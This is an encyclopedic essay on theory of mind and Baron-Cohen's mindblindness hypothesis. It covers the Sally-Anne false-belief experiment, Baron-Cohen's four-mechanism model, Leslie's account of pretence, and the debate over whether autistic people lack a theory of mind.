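# Mindblindness: inferring other minds, acting on the inference, and judging whether machines can do either

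## Theory of mind and the Sally–Anne experiment

Mindblindness is the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's name for a missing or impaired theory of mind. A theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and to other people. These states include beliefs, desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge, and they help to explain what someone does. A neighbour who sees a man patting his pockets at his front door and thinks "he believes he has lost his keys" is using this ability. Many authors call it mindreading or mentalizing.

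Baron-Cohen proposed mindblindness as an explanation of autism, a developmental condition that affects social communication. He later proposed four mental mechanisms behind the ability he thought autistic people lacked. Other researchers dispute that autistic people are mindblind. The debate stems from a 1985 experiment that used little more than two dolls, a basket, a box and a marble. Psychologists still use its story, and computer scientists now give versions of it to AI systems. The experiment was designed to address a problem that philosophers had noticed in 1978 in research on a chimpanzee.

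### A question about chimpanzees

Premack and Woodruff (1978), two primate researchers, asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind". They chose the word "theory" because nobody can observe a belief or an intention directly, only infer it, and because the purpose of these inferences is to predict what the other individual will do. They thought people attribute purpose, or intention, more widely than any other mental state, followed closely by knowing, believing, guessing, doubting and pretending.

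The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had years of experience with laboratory tasks and had watched a lot of commercial television. She was shown short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach some bananas. The bananas were overhead, outside the bars, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. A trainer froze the last five seconds of the tape, gave Sarah two photographs, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. One photograph showed a solution, such as the man stepping onto a box. Sarah chose the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three of her errors were on the problem with the cement blocks. In a later series, she chose a key for an actor locked in a cage and a burning wick for an actor shivering beside a heater that wasn't working.

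Premack and Woodruff favoured the explanation that Sarah thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They also considered alternatives. She could not have just matched objects on the tape to objects in the photographs, because every banana scene contained the same objects. She might have been completing a familiar sequence of events. She might also have chosen what she would have done in the man's place, which would require her to see his purpose but not to think about what he knew.

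To check this last possibility, Premack and Woodruff filmed the banana problems with two different actors. Sarah chose the good outcome eight times out of eight for her favourite trainer, but only twice out of eight for a man she had shown no affection for. Otherwise she chose photographs in which, for instance, he fell over the box. Her choices therefore depended on the actor, which is evidence about her likes and dislikes more than about her grasp of anyone's beliefs. A test of whether she took account of an actor's knowledge went less well. Premack and Woodruff filmed a four-year-old girl and a woman attempting the same six tasks, to see whether Sarah would expect less of the child. Sarah picked the correct solution five times out of six for each of them. They then recalled that children of about that age can do all six tasks, and called the result indeterminate.

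### Why the belief has to be false

The journal printed replies alongside the article, including three from the philosophers Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman. According to Balmaceda (2016), in *Three decades of False Belief Task*, all three pointed out that the same test was missing. To find out whether an animal has the concept of belief, an experimenter must test whether it can distinguish the state of the world from what someone else believes it to be.

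Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, reconstruct the reasoning behind the task, which they credit to Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, and to other commentators. Suppose A knows there is chocolate in a basket and expects B, who is searching for food, to look there. A may have thought "B believes the chocolate is in the basket", or simply "the chocolate is in the basket". As long as B's belief is true, both thoughts lead to the same prediction, so an experimenter who sees only the prediction cannot tell which one A had. Now suppose A knows that someone moved the chocolate to a box while B was away. If A still expects B to look in the basket, A is basing the prediction on B's belief rather than on where the chocolate is.

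Balmaceda recounts that Harman proposed a test along these lines for chimpanzees. One chimpanzee watches a second one see a banana go into an opaque pot. The experimenter then moves the banana to another pot nearby while the second chimpanzee is distracted. If the first chimpanzee expects the second to search the original pot, it has some conception of belief. Dennett had been thinking about false beliefs since watching an Italian puppet show in 1964, according to the notes for his episode of the podcast Neurodiving, *An Intellectualist Fossil*. He wanted experimenters to look for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter because he thought answers to spoken questions would be impossible to interpret, but the psychologists who took up the idea used spoken questions.

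In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned the philosophers' suggestion into a task for children. The child and another person both see that *x* is the case. While the other person is absent, the child sees *x* change to *y*. The child now knows that *y* is the case and has enough information to work out that the other person still believes *x*.

In their story, a boy called Maxi helps his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard, then goes out to play. While he is out, his mother uses some of the chocolate for a cake, puts the rest in a green cupboard and leaves. Maxi comes back hungry, and the children are asked where he will look for the chocolate. According to the summary in *Can Infants Reason About Beliefs?* (Antilici, 2018), most three- and four-year-olds pointed to the green cupboard, where the chocolate was. Five-year-olds split about evenly, and nearly all of the older children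 pointed to the blue cupboard.

Wimmer and Perner also asked what Maxi would say. In one continuation, which Balmaceda describes, Maxi's brother wants the chocolate too, and Maxi decides to mislead him. Since Maxi is wrong about where the chocolate is, he may send his brother to it while trying to lie. To follow this, a child has to start from Maxi's false belief and then work out what Maxi would say to deceive his brother.

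Later studies have mostly found that children succeed at a somewhat younger age. Antilici reports a 2001 analysis in which Henry Wellman, David Cross and Julanne Watson pooled 178 studies. Four-year-olds scored above chance. Young three-year-olds scored below it, which means they consistently named the place where the object really was rather than guessing. Performance at a given age differed between countries, but it improved with age in all of them.

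Experiments that don't ask children a question have found signs of the ability in much younger children. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon let 15-month-old infants watch a woman put a toy in a green box. While she was away, the toy moved to a yellow box. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she reached for the yellow box than if she reached for the green one, as though surprised that she chose the box that held the toy. Antilici argues that infants do reason about beliefs. Others think the infants may instead have learned rules about behaviour, such as that people search where they last saw an object, and psychologists have not settled the matter.

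Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed the evidence on chimpanzees thirty years after the original question. They found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but none that they understand false beliefs. A later experiment came closer to finding such evidence. Discover Wildlife reports that great apes who had learned that a barrier was see-through expected an actor to behave as if he had seen through it too. The apes seemed to use their own experience to work out what someone else could see.

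### Sally, Anne and the marble

Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?*, applied the false-belief task to autism. Leslie had recently proposed that pretend play and theory of mind both depend on a single capacity to represent a representation, that is, to think about someone taking something to be so. He thought this capacity began to develop in the second year of life. Autistic children were known to pretend little, even when their IQs were high, while children with Down's syndrome and much lower IQs did pretend. If autistic children lacked the capacity Leslie described, they should also have trouble attributing beliefs.

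If only autistic children had been tested, any failure could have been due to general intellectual disability. Baron-Cohen and colleagues therefore selected autistic children of relatively high ability (mean IQ 82) and compared them with children with Down's syndrome (mean IQ 64) and typically developing preschool children. They described ability by mental age, the age at which an average child earns the same score on a test.

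| Group | Children | Mean age | Mean nonverbal mental age | Mean verbal mental age | Passed both trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 11 years 11 months | 9 years 3 months | 5 years 5 months | 4 (20%) |
| Down's syndrome | 14 | 10 years 11 months | 5 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months | 12 (86%) |
| Typically developing | 27 | 4 years 5 months | assumed equal to age | assumed equal to age | 23 (85%) |

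On average, then, the autistic children were ahead of both other groups, even on the verbal measure, where their advantage was smaller.

Each child met two dolls, Sally and Anne, and the experimenter checked that the child knew which was which. Sally put a marble in her basket and left. Anne then hid the marble in her own box. When Sally came back, the experimenter asked the *belief question*: "Where will Sally look for her marble?" A child who pointed to the basket passed. The experimenter also asked the *reality question*, "Where is the marble really?", and the *memory question*, "Where was the marble in the beginning?" He then repeated the scene with the marble hidden in his own pocket, which gave the child three places to point to.

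All 61 children answered the reality and memory questions correctly on both trials. On the belief question, 16 of the 20 autistic children failed both times, while the great majority of children in the other two groups passed both times. Baron-Cohen and colleagues reported that this difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

A child who had lost track of the story, missed Anne's move, or forgotten where the marble started would have got at least one of the two control questions wrong. The autistic children who failed the belief question got both right, so they knew all they needed to about the marble, but they did not answer from Sally's position.

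The second trial helps rule out other explanations for failure. On the first trial, a child could fail because they liked the box or because they gave wrong answers on purpose. On the second, the marble was in the experimenter's pocket, so a child who liked the box would still have pointed to it, and a child who was wrong on purpose could have chosen either of two wrong places. All 16 autistic children who failed pointed to the pocket, where the marble really was, and none pointed to the box. Random pointing fits the results poorly too. A child who guessed on both trials would have had an even chance of passing exactly one, but none of the 20 autistic children did.

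The two controls do not rule out every other explanation. Saxe (2008), in *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, recalls that many scientists at the time suspected a problem with impulse control, because a child has to resist pointing to where the marble actually is. The reality question does not test this, since the tempting answer is the right one. In 1990 Debbie Zaitchik devised a task that requires the same restraint but involves no one's beliefs. Sally takes an instant photograph of the ball in its basket, Anne moves the ball, and the child, who has not seen the photograph, has to say where the ball will be in it. Two separate teams, one including Baron-Cohen and the other Leslie, gave this task to autistic children, who passed it but still failed the false-belief task. This is better evidence than the 1985 experiment alone that the difficulty had something to do with beliefs in particular.

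The same comparison weakens the usual interpretation of three-year-olds' mistakes about Sally. Bloom and German point out that typically developing three-year-olds also fail the photograph task, so these mistakes may come from a general difficulty in setting aside what they can see is true. They also find it odd to class typical three-year-olds with older autistic children, because the two groups may give the same wrong answer about the marble, but the three-year-olds are far better at pretending, conversation and influencing what other people do. Bloom and German conclude that an experimenter can learn a good deal about a child who passes a false-belief task, but not necessarily about one who fails.

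Baron-Cohen and colleagues also cautioned that their result concerns beliefs and does not extend to every way of taking another point of view. A child can often use spatial reasoning alone to work out what a doll on the far side of a table can see, and Peter Hobson had already shown that autistic children do this as well as their mental age predicts.

### Beliefs about beliefs

Psychologists call a belief about the world a *first-order* belief, and a belief about someone else's belief a *second-order* belief. Sally's belief about where the marble is is first-order. Suppose instead that Sally had peeped through the window and seen Anne move the marble, and that Anne had not noticed her. Sally would know where the marble was, but Anne would have a false second-order belief that Sally thought it was still in the basket. A child asked where Anne expects Sally to look must therefore keep track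 of what Anne thinks Sally believes.

Tasks are named for the order of the belief that the child has to attribute, so the 1985 experiment is a first-order task. (Baron-Cohen and colleagues used "second-order representation" to mean a representation of a representation, which children already need to understand Sally's mistake about the marble.) Children can usually answer second-order questions, such as what John thinks Mary thinks, about two years after they first pass first-order tasks. An early study of this ability, *John thinks that Mary thinks that…*, tested children aged five to ten. Premack and Woodruff had set such embedded cases aside, remarking that people become uncomfortable at about four steps.

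### Attribution and use

Attributing a mental state and using it are separate abilities. *Attribution* means working out which mental state a person is in, and *use* means letting that mental state guide one's own interpretation, prediction, judgment or action. Premack later included both in his description of theory of mind. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) quotes him as writing that apes would have a theory of mind if they "attribute states of mind to the other one, and use these states".

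For example, a manager might move a three o'clock meeting to two and announce the change while one employee is on leave. A colleague is asked when she thinks the meeting starts, and he says "three", correctly attributing a belief to her. At two o'clock, she is absent. If he rings her, or tells the others that she will probably turn up in an hour, he is using what he knows about her belief. If he just thinks how rude she is, he has attributed the right belief to her but not used it, and no question about her beliefs would have revealed this failure.

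Children can also take another person's knowledge into account well before they can pass the Sally–Anne task. Bloom and German describe a 1996 experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf. Sometimes a parent was in the room to see it, and sometimes not. Nobody asked the children what the parent knew, but when they later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards its place if the parent had not seen it put there.

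The belief question in the 1985 experiment, "Where will Sally look?", requires a child to attribute a belief to Sally and then use it to predict her action. A wrong answer does not show which step failed. Baron-Cohen and colleagues described their result as a failure to "employ" a theory of mind, which could mean a failure at either step, but they explained it as an inability to represent mental states, which is a failure of attribution. The children's pointing alone does not establish that explanation, though their success with photographs lends it some support.

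Before giving their results, Baron-Cohen and colleagues allowed that autistic children might "have a theory of mind and still exhibit incompetence", since social competence depends on many things. The four autistic children who passed may be examples, because their diagnosis by definition involves social impairment. They were between 10 and 15 years old and unremarkable for their group in age and mental age, and other children as old and as able had failed. Baron-Cohen and colleagues thought that the four deserved further study. They predicted that any such children who really could represent beliefs would be capable of pretend play, and that their social difficulties would follow a different pattern from those of the children who failed.

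## Baron-Cohen's four mechanisms for reading minds

Children usually pass the Sally–Anne task from about the age of four, but autism begins long before that. In 1993 the psychiatrists Michael Rutter and Anthony Bailey objected that the core of a condition that develops by the end of the first year cannot be the lack of an ability that no child shows until the preschool years. Baron-Cohen replied in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Autism* that theory of mind has precursors in infancy, and that these already develop differently in autistic children.

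Baron-Cohen set out the precursors in a 1994 paper and then, for a wider readership, in the 1995 book *Mindblindness*. In *Does the Study of Autism Justify Minimalist Innate Modularity?*, Baron-Cohen (1998) traces the term "mindblindness" to a paper he published in 1990. He applies it to an impairment that varies in degree, so a "mindblind" person may still have some ability to think about minds.

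### From movement and gaze to belief

The model has four mechanisms. Two work from early infancy and pass their results to a third, which supplies the fourth. Chakrabarti and Baron-Cohen (2006) describe them in *Empathizing* as follows.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality Detector (ID) | Movement that seems self-propelled | Agent wants object ("Mother wants the cup") | Before 9 months, perhaps at birth |
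| Eye Direction Detector (EDD) | Eyes, or anything that looks like eyes | Agent sees object ("Mother sees the cup") | Before 9 months, perhaps at birth |
| Shared Attention Mechanism (SAM) | Results from ID and EDD | Self and agent see the same object ("Mother sees that I see the cup") | 9 to 14 months |
| Theory of Mind Mechanism (ToMM) | Results from SAM | Agent takes an attitude to a proposition ("Mother thinks this cup contains water") | 2 to 4 years |

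Suppose a small girl is playing while her father looks at a toy rabbit on a shelf, gets up and walks towards it. Because he moves under his own power, ID represents his walking as aimed at something he wants, the rabbit. A shape that moved as if alive would also trigger ID, and a sound or a touch might too, since ID does not depend on sight. Baron-Cohen drew on Premack's 1990 proposal that infants interpret self-propelled movement as intentional.

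EDD detects whether the father's eyes point at the girl or elsewhere, and it represents what he is looking at ("Dad sees the rabbit"). The main evidence that something like this is innate is that newborns prefer looking at faces, which experimenters have replicated many times since the 1950s. This preference would draw infants' attention to the eyes, but it doesn't show that they take the eyes to be *seeing* anything, as a mindreading mechanism must.

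So far the girl has represented two facts about her father, each connecting one agent with one object. Baron-Cohen called such representations *dyadic*. Neither connects her father with her. When she follows his gaze she sees the rabbit too, and SAM compares what she perceives with what he perceives. It puts one dyadic representation inside another to make a *triadic* one: Dad sees that I see the rabbit. SAM also links EDD to ID, so even before her father leaves his chair, the girl can infer from his gaze that he wants the rabbit.

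Infants start to check where other people are looking, and to point things out to them, at around the age Baron-Cohen gave for SAM. In a study he published in 1989, autistic children under five pointed to ask for things but not to share an interest in them. He argued that only pointing to share requires a child to monitor someone else's attention, so this pattern would be expected if SAM alone had failed. But the same pattern would also be expected if the children could represent shared attention but had little wish to share it.

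Now the father goes to answer the door, and the dog carries the rabbit behind the sofa. The girl sees this, but her father doesn't. When he comes back, she can't tell what he believes from his eyes or movements alone. To represent "Dad thinks the rabbit is on the shelf", she needs ToMM, which handles knowing, believing and pretending. Leslie (2000), who proposed ToMM, says it works spontaneously whenever a child attends to what someone is doing, and fast enough to keep up with a conversation.

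ToMM also links mental states by rules, one of which is that people know about what they have seen. In 1990, Chris Pratt and Peter Bryant tested children's grasp of this rule with a closed box and two dolls, one of which touched the box while the other looked inside. Typically developing three- and four-year-olds could say which doll knew what was in the box. Baron-Cohen reports that autistic children with a mental age above four, given the same test, chose the doll that had only touched the box as often as the one that had looked inside.

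Leslie and Frith (1990), in *Prospects for a Cognitive Neuropsychology of Autism*, describe a similar failure. A woman watched an experimenter hide a counter and left the room, and the child then hid an identical counter somewhere else. More than half of the autistic children failed when asked where the woman would look for a counter, though their average verbal mental age was about seven. Some pointed to where they had hidden the second counter and said she knew about it. The woman's belief was true but incomplete, so the children's difficulty cannot have been only with false beliefs.

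### Decoupling, or how to hold a belief one does not share

ToMM has to solve a problem that does not arise for the other mechanisms. The girl believes that the rabbit is behind the sofa. To think about her father's belief, she must also hold "the rabbit is on the shelf" in mind without coming to believe it.

Leslie (1987), in *Pretense and Representation*, approached this problem through pretend play. Evolution ought to favour minds that represent the world accurately, yet children between 18 and 24 months old start treating bananas as telephones. If a child simply attached her concept of a telephone to the banana, the concept would stretch to cover bananas, and the more she pretended, the less useful her concepts would become. Eventually she would believe that the banana was a telephone, and could no longer pretend that it was. Leslie called this *representational abuse*. Other people's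 pretending poses a similar danger, since an infant who took her mother's conversation with a banana at face value would learn something false about bananas or about her mother.

His solution was *decoupling*. The child's mind copies a representation, such as "this is a banana", and places the copy in the mental equivalent of quotation marks. The original continues to guide how she deals with the real banana. The copy no longer counts as a description of the world, so she can change it to "it is a telephone" without damaging what she knows. In Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, the full representation has four parts:

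| Agent | Attitude | Anchor in the real situation | Decoupled description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | pretends | of this banana | "it is a telephone" |
| Sally | believes | of this marble | "it is in the basket" |

The two rows have the same form but different attitudes. This shared form is Leslie's link between pretend play and belief, and it explains why Baron-Cohen and colleagues expected a child who couldn't do one to have trouble with the other.

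Leslie also argued from logic. A child can pretend that one object is another, that an object has a property it lacks, or that there is an object where there is none. Philosophers had noticed three matching oddities in sentences about belief. Sarah-Jane may believe that the prime minister lives at 10 Downing Street without believing that Mrs Thatcher, the prime minister when Leslie was writing, lives there. John may believe that the cat is white whatever colour it is. Jacqueline may believe that the king of France is bald although France has no king. Quotation marks have all these effects at once, because they suspend the normal connection between words and things. Leslie used this to explain why the three kinds of pretence emerge together, and why children start to understand other people's pretending when they begin to pretend themselves.

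Decoupling works only if reasoning keeps what is inside the quotation marks separate from what is outside them. "The empty cup is full" is a contradiction, but "I pretend the empty cup is full" is not, because *empty* describes the real cup and *full* is part of the pretence. "I pretend the cup is both empty and full" is contradictory again, because both words are inside the pretence. Causal inferences stay within the pretence too, so a child who knows that liquid spills from an upturned cup can infer that, in the game, her pretend tea has soaked the table.

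Leslie tested this on ten children aged 26 to 36 months, who joined in a birthday party for toy animals. Each child "filled" two cups from a toy bottle. The experimenter turned one cup upside down, shook it, put it back, and asked which cup was full and which was empty, though both were really empty. All ten children answered correctly, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. When a toy seal upturned a cup over a pig's head, the children said things like "he got wet" or wiped the pig with a tissue. The only failures in the experiment came from two children who said they didn't know or gave no answer.

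These children could clearly reason inside a pretence and keep it apart from the facts. It is harder to tell whether they represented the experimenter as *pretending*, which a theory of mind requires. Perner proposed instead that young children understand pretence as a kind of behaviour, acting as if something were true. Leslie replied that a person with a false belief also acts as if something were true, so anyone who explains a two-year-old's grasp of pretence this way should explain a four-year-old's grasp of false belief the same way. Friedman and Leslie (2007) added that if the behavioural account were right, children would often mistake ordinary actions for pretence.

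Leslie's account is also incomplete, because a child who has the concept of pretending still needs some other way to recognise which of her mother's actions are pretence. In *Pretend Play as Twin Earth*, Lillard (2001) called the exact connection between pretend play and theory of mind controversial.

If pretence and belief share a format, we also need to explain why children pretend by the age of two but fail false-belief tasks until about four. One possibility Leslie considered was that the two concepts place different demands on the rest of the mind. He noted that beliefs are normally true, whereas pretences are normally false. Children would therefore be tempted to give the marble's real location when asked about Sally's belief, but a child pretending that a banana is a telephone would not expect it to ring.

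### Blind children and autistic children

Baron-Cohen justified dividing the system into these four parts by pointing to children who seemed to lack some parts but not others. Children blind from birth get nothing from EDD. According to Chakrabarti and Baron-Cohen, they can still develop shared attention through hearing and touch, because ID works through any of the senses and can supply SAM on its own. They can then develop ToMM. Autistic children, on this account, have a working ID and EDD and can represent what people want and see. Their difficulty starts at SAM, which leaves ToMM without the triadic representations it needs. *Reader of the pack* (1996), psychologist Suzanne Hala's review of the book in Times Higher Education, sums up the design as one in which a child can manage without EDD, but not without ID or SAM.

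The most striking support for an early failure comes from a screening study in Britain. Health visitors, the nurses who check on young children there, looked for joint attention and pretend play in 16,000 children at 18 months. Baron-Cohen reports that 12 children showed neither, and that 11 of them turned out to have an autism spectrum disorder. At that age a typical child has had a working SAM for several months but has barely begun to use ToMM.

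The result is impressive as a prediction about those 12 children, although other autistic children could have passed the check at 18 months and received a diagnosis later. It is less informative about the mechanism, because the 12 also lacked pretend play, which Baron-Cohen attributed to ToMM. Their results therefore fit damage to both mechanisms as well as they fit a failure of SAM that held ToMM back. Leslie thought that autism damages ToMM itself. Both men could expect an autistic child to fail the Sally–Anne task, but joint attention goes wrong first, which favours Baron-Cohen. To show that one failure causes the other, researchers would need to improve shared attention in autistic children and find that their understanding of belief improved as a result.

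The link between SAM and ToMM is also the least specified part of the model. In 1998 Baron-Cohen still left open whether ToMM was a mature form of SAM or a separate mechanism that SAM triggers. If it were separate, something other than shared attention might conceivably trigger it. Kumagai (2004) pointed out that typical children acquire ToMM about three years after SAM, and proposed two intermediate stages. Children develop in many other ways during those three years, including learning to talk, so a delay in understanding beliefs could have causes unrelated to SAM.

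Blind children do not fit the model perfectly either. In 1997, Hobson and others suggested that blind children may be late to develop a theory of mind. A slower route to shared attention would explain a delay, but so would having less of the relevant experience, if children learn about minds from experience.

Leslie and Frith cite a 1988 study in which high-ability autistic children had trouble understanding desires, particularly unfulfilled ones. ID represents only that an agent wants an object. To understand that someone wants things to be different, a child has to represent a situation that does not exist, which by Leslie's reasoning requires decoupling. An autistic child may therefore have an intact ID and still not understand why someone is disappointed.

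### Why evolution might have built such a system

Baron-Cohen's group approached autism by asking whether humans have ancient, specialised mechanisms for dealing with one another, and whether a genetic cause could impair these without affecting the rest of the mind. According to Times Higher Education's summary of the book, he connected mindreading with the size of social groups. The larger the group, the more relationships each member must track, and the greater the advantage of predicting behaviour from mental states. Hala found this credible but somewhat speculative. She thought Baron-Cohen had passed too quickly over language, which lets people tell one another what they are thinking and check that they have understood.

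In the book's foreword, *The language of the eyes as an evolved language of mind*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1995) make a more general argument by comparing the perception of minds to the perception of colour. People experience colour as a property of objects, but specialised circuits in the brain compute it without anyone noticing. They think the same is true of the beliefs and desires people perceive in one another. Since nobody can observe a belief, a mind that learns only by associating one observed thing with another could never connect a glance with a belief.

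Tooby and Cosmides argue that natural selection has no such limit. Ancestors whose brains happened to treat a glance as a sign of wanting left more descendants if their guesses proved useful. Over many generations, selection could build in the connection between what people can observe and what they can't. This is what Tooby and Cosmides mean by a universal language of the eyes. They compare a person with an impaired ToMM, who lives in the same physical world as everyone else but cannot perceive the minds in it, to someone who is colour-blind or blind.

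The argument works well against the simplest kind of learning but is weaker against learners who can infer hidden causes, as people do when they learn about germs. It also leaves open how much natural selection had to build in. A strong interest in faces, followed by a long childhood among talkative adults, might have served human ancestors just as well as an innate concept of belief.

Baron-Cohen cited a 1991 study by Jeremy Avis and Paul Harris as evidence of biological control, because it suggested that children in very different cultures pass theory-of-mind tests at roughly the same age. However, the larger analysis by Wellman, Cross and Watson found differences between countries. Even if children in every culture passed at exactly the same age, the result would be hard to interpret, since they all grow up around people with eyes, faces and purposes.

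### Innate modules or ordinary learning

In this debate, a module is a part of the mind dedicated to one kind of information, and Leslie and his allies think it is at least partly innate. Baron-Cohen compares several views of what a newborn must already have. Leslie's view attributes the most to newborns, including an innate ToMM that introduces concepts such as believing and pretending. Baron-Cohen objects that this assumes a great deal is innate on little evidence. In his own "minimalist" version, ID, EDD and SAM are innate, and ToMM develops from what they provide.

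John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed a still sparser account, in which an innate mechanism called CONSPEC draws newborns' attention to face-like patterns and another, CONLERN, leads them to learn about faces. In this account, infants look at eyes because eyes move a lot, and they acquire anything like EDD as a skill. Theorists of general learning drop even these two mechanisms and hold that a capable learner surrounded by people will become an expert on them.

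Baron-Cohen accepted that autism alone cannot show that theory of mind is a module. It would be circular to cite autistic children's difficulties as proof of the module and then explain those difficulties by saying the module is broken. He therefore looked for other people whose theory of mind was intact while another ability was impaired, or vice versa. One patient had a severe language impairment and an intact theory of mind. Some people with Tourette's syndrome had poor executive function, the ability to plan and control one's actions, but could still reason about mental states. A university academic with Asperger's syndrome, then a separate diagnosis for autistic people without a language delay, showed the reverse pattern. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, could have a low IQ and an intact theory of mind.

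These cases make it hard to treat theory of mind as just another name for intelligence, language or self-control. But as Baron-Cohen pointed out, they don't show whether it is innate. Reading is learned, yet a brain injury can take away an adult's ability to read without affecting speech.

Saxe (2006), in *The neuroscience of theory of mind*, adds that no dedicated mechanism could pass a false-belief task alone. A child also has to understand the story, remember who was where, and produce an answer. Researchers dispute whether children need a mechanism for beliefs in addition to these general abilities.

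Evidence from infants is no more decisive. Newborns' preference for faces seems to support innate mechanisms, but Baron-Cohen conceded that they might simply like looking at complicated things. He suggested checking whether newborns who later turn out to be autistic lack the preference, but no one had done so by 1998. In 1995 Valerie Corkum and Chris Moore chose infants of eight to nine months who didn't yet follow gaze spontaneously and used conditioning to teach them to do it, with partial success. Reward can therefore help infants learn to follow gaze, although they may not normally learn it that way.

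The psychologists Carpendale and Lewis keep Baron-Cohen's emphasis on shared attention but reject his mechanisms. They think children develop social understanding by taking part in triadic interaction, in which a child and another person deal with the world together. In Baron-Cohen's account, shared attention instead supplies representations to a mechanism. Both accounts predict that a toddler who rarely shares attention will later have trouble understanding beliefs, so the screening results don't favor either account.

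### Hobson's objection from emotional contact

Hobson thought Leslie had the order backwards. In a 1990 paper he argued that infants first perceive other people's feelings and attitudes directly, and derive from this contact the idea that others have experiences of their own. In 1943 Leo Kanner had described autism as a disturbance of emotional contact. Hobson took a similar view and saw the difficulties with pretending and belief as later consequences.

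Leslie and Frith replied in the same issue of the journal. They accepted that infants may be sensitive to other people's emotions from the start, but distinguished this from understanding that someone is upset *about* something. An infant who sees a strange object and checks her mother's expression can learn from the reaction whether the object is dangerous, without attributing any thought to her mother. To understand that "Mum is afraid the dog will bite", a child has to represent the content of the fear, and Hobson had not explained how emotional contact could give her that ability.

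Their point is also a problem for Baron-Cohen. If an infant can read her mother's expression without representing her mother's mind, she may be able to follow her mother's gaze without doing so either, by learning that interesting things tend to lie where her mother looks. "Mother sees that I see the cup" is a far more elaborate thought than the behaviour requires. Leslie and Frith themselves thought there was too little evidence to tell whether pointing and other early gestures involve representing mental states.

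Leslie and Frith had better evidence against a general emotional impairment in older children. In a 1986 experiment by Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, autistic children arranged pictures to make stories. They did best on mechanical stories, and did as well as typically developing four-year-olds on stories about everyday social behaviour, including interactions between two people. They were at chance on stories that made sense only in terms of what a character expected, such as one about a girl who thinks her teddy bear is behind her. Children with Down's syndrome did significantly better on these. Since the social stories also had emotional content, Leslie and Frith concluded that the autistic children's problem was with mental states, not with emotion or social life in general. But a child can arrange pictures of someone getting dressed by knowing how people get dressed. The experiment also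 provides little evidence about whether emotional contact had been missing in infancy, when Hobson thought it mattered.

The evidence about infancy itself was thin. Leslie and Frith cite a survey in which about half of parents remembered nothing unusual about their autistic child's first year. In another survey, of 93 able autistic people, 60% had reportedly been normally affectionate as infants. Both surveys relied on memories, often from years later, and neither asked the parents of other children the same questions. Hobson's own early experiments found that autistic children had more trouble than others matching emotions across faces, voices and gestures, but the difference largely disappeared when he used standardised photographs of faces.

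Baron-Cohen later decided that the model did need a mechanism for emotions. In 2005, as part of a broader account of empathy, he added an Emotion Detector, noting that infants can distinguish emotional expressions by three months. Like ID and EDD, it supplied information to SAM, a much smaller role than Hobson had given to feeling.

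## Are autistic people mindblind?

The four mechanisms are a theory of why autistic people might be mindblind. Whether they are depends on which of two claims is meant. The strong claim is that autistic people lack a theory of mind. The weak claim is that, on average, they find it harder than other people to work out what someone thinks, wants or feels. If the strong claim is about all autistic people, one autistic person with a theory of mind is enough to refute it. The weak claim compares averages, so it could be true even if many autistic people were excellent mindreaders.

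Baron-Cohen's position has been somewhere between the two. *Empirical Failures of the Claim* (Gernsbacher and Yergeau, 2019) lists six publications in which he called mindblindness "universal in applying to all individuals on the autistic spectrum", though he also wrote that it comes in degrees. Other writers left out the degrees, including the philosopher David Livingstone Smith, who wrote that autistic people "live in a world in which nothing has a mind".

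The strong claim had exceptions from the start, since four of the twenty autistic children passed the Sally–Anne task in 1985. Later results varied widely. In a draft of *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind*, the philosopher Travis LaCroix (2023) cites three studies, in which 85%, 45% and 10% of autistic participants failed.

Gernsbacher and Yergeau also list nineteen studies, most by researchers outside the theory-of-mind tradition, in which autistic people understood what others intended, wanted or thought. In one, researchers secretly filmed autistic adults in conversation, and the adults inferred their partner's thoughts and feelings as well as a comparison group did. Most of the nineteen concern goals and intentions, which Baron-Cohen expected autistic children to understand, because in his model their Intentionality Detector works. But in one study, autistic preschool children understood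 that a thought bubble shows what someone is thinking and that the thought can be false, a result that is much harder to reconcile with a missing theory of mind.

Anyone who claims that all autistic people lack a theory of mind has to explain why so many pass tests of it. In 1994 the psychologist Francesca Happé suggested that they might really have a theory of mind, or might be "hacking out" the answer with some other strategy. Gernsbacher and Yergeau find the second idea implausible, since the strategy is usually supposed to rely on language, and autistic people have more trouble with communication on average. This objection isn't decisive, because the autistic people who pass tend to be those with the best language. The bigger problem is that "hacking" explains nothing unless people who hack also differ in some other way from people who have a theory of mind. One place to look for a difference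 is unprompted behaviour. Some autistic adults who answer correctly when asked do not seem to anticipate spontaneously what a mistaken person will do.

### Harder tests

Researchers also responded to the passes by devising more demanding tests, which they could give to older children and adults.

| Test | What the participant does | What the early studies reported |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order false belief (1989) | Says what one character thinks another character believes | Autistic children who could pass a first-order task tended to fail |
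| Strange Stories (1994) | Explains why a character said something that wasn't literally true, such as a white lie or a double bluff | Autistic people who had passed false-belief tasks gave poorer explanations |
| Faux pas (1999) | Says whether anyone in a story said something they shouldn't have, and why | Autistic children were worse at detecting the blunders |
| Animated Triangles (2000) | Describes a short film of moving triangles | Autistic children's accounts of what the triangles were thinking fitted the film less well |
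| Reading the Mind in the Eyes (2001 version) | Looks at a photograph of someone's eyes and picks one of four words for the person's state of mind | Autistic adults chose the expected word less often |

In one faux pas story, a woman shows a friend her new curtains and the friend says she doesn't like them. The participant has to notice the remark, explain what was wrong with it, say what the friend should have said, and describe what both women were thinking. A participant could understand the faux pas and still lose marks for explaining it poorly.

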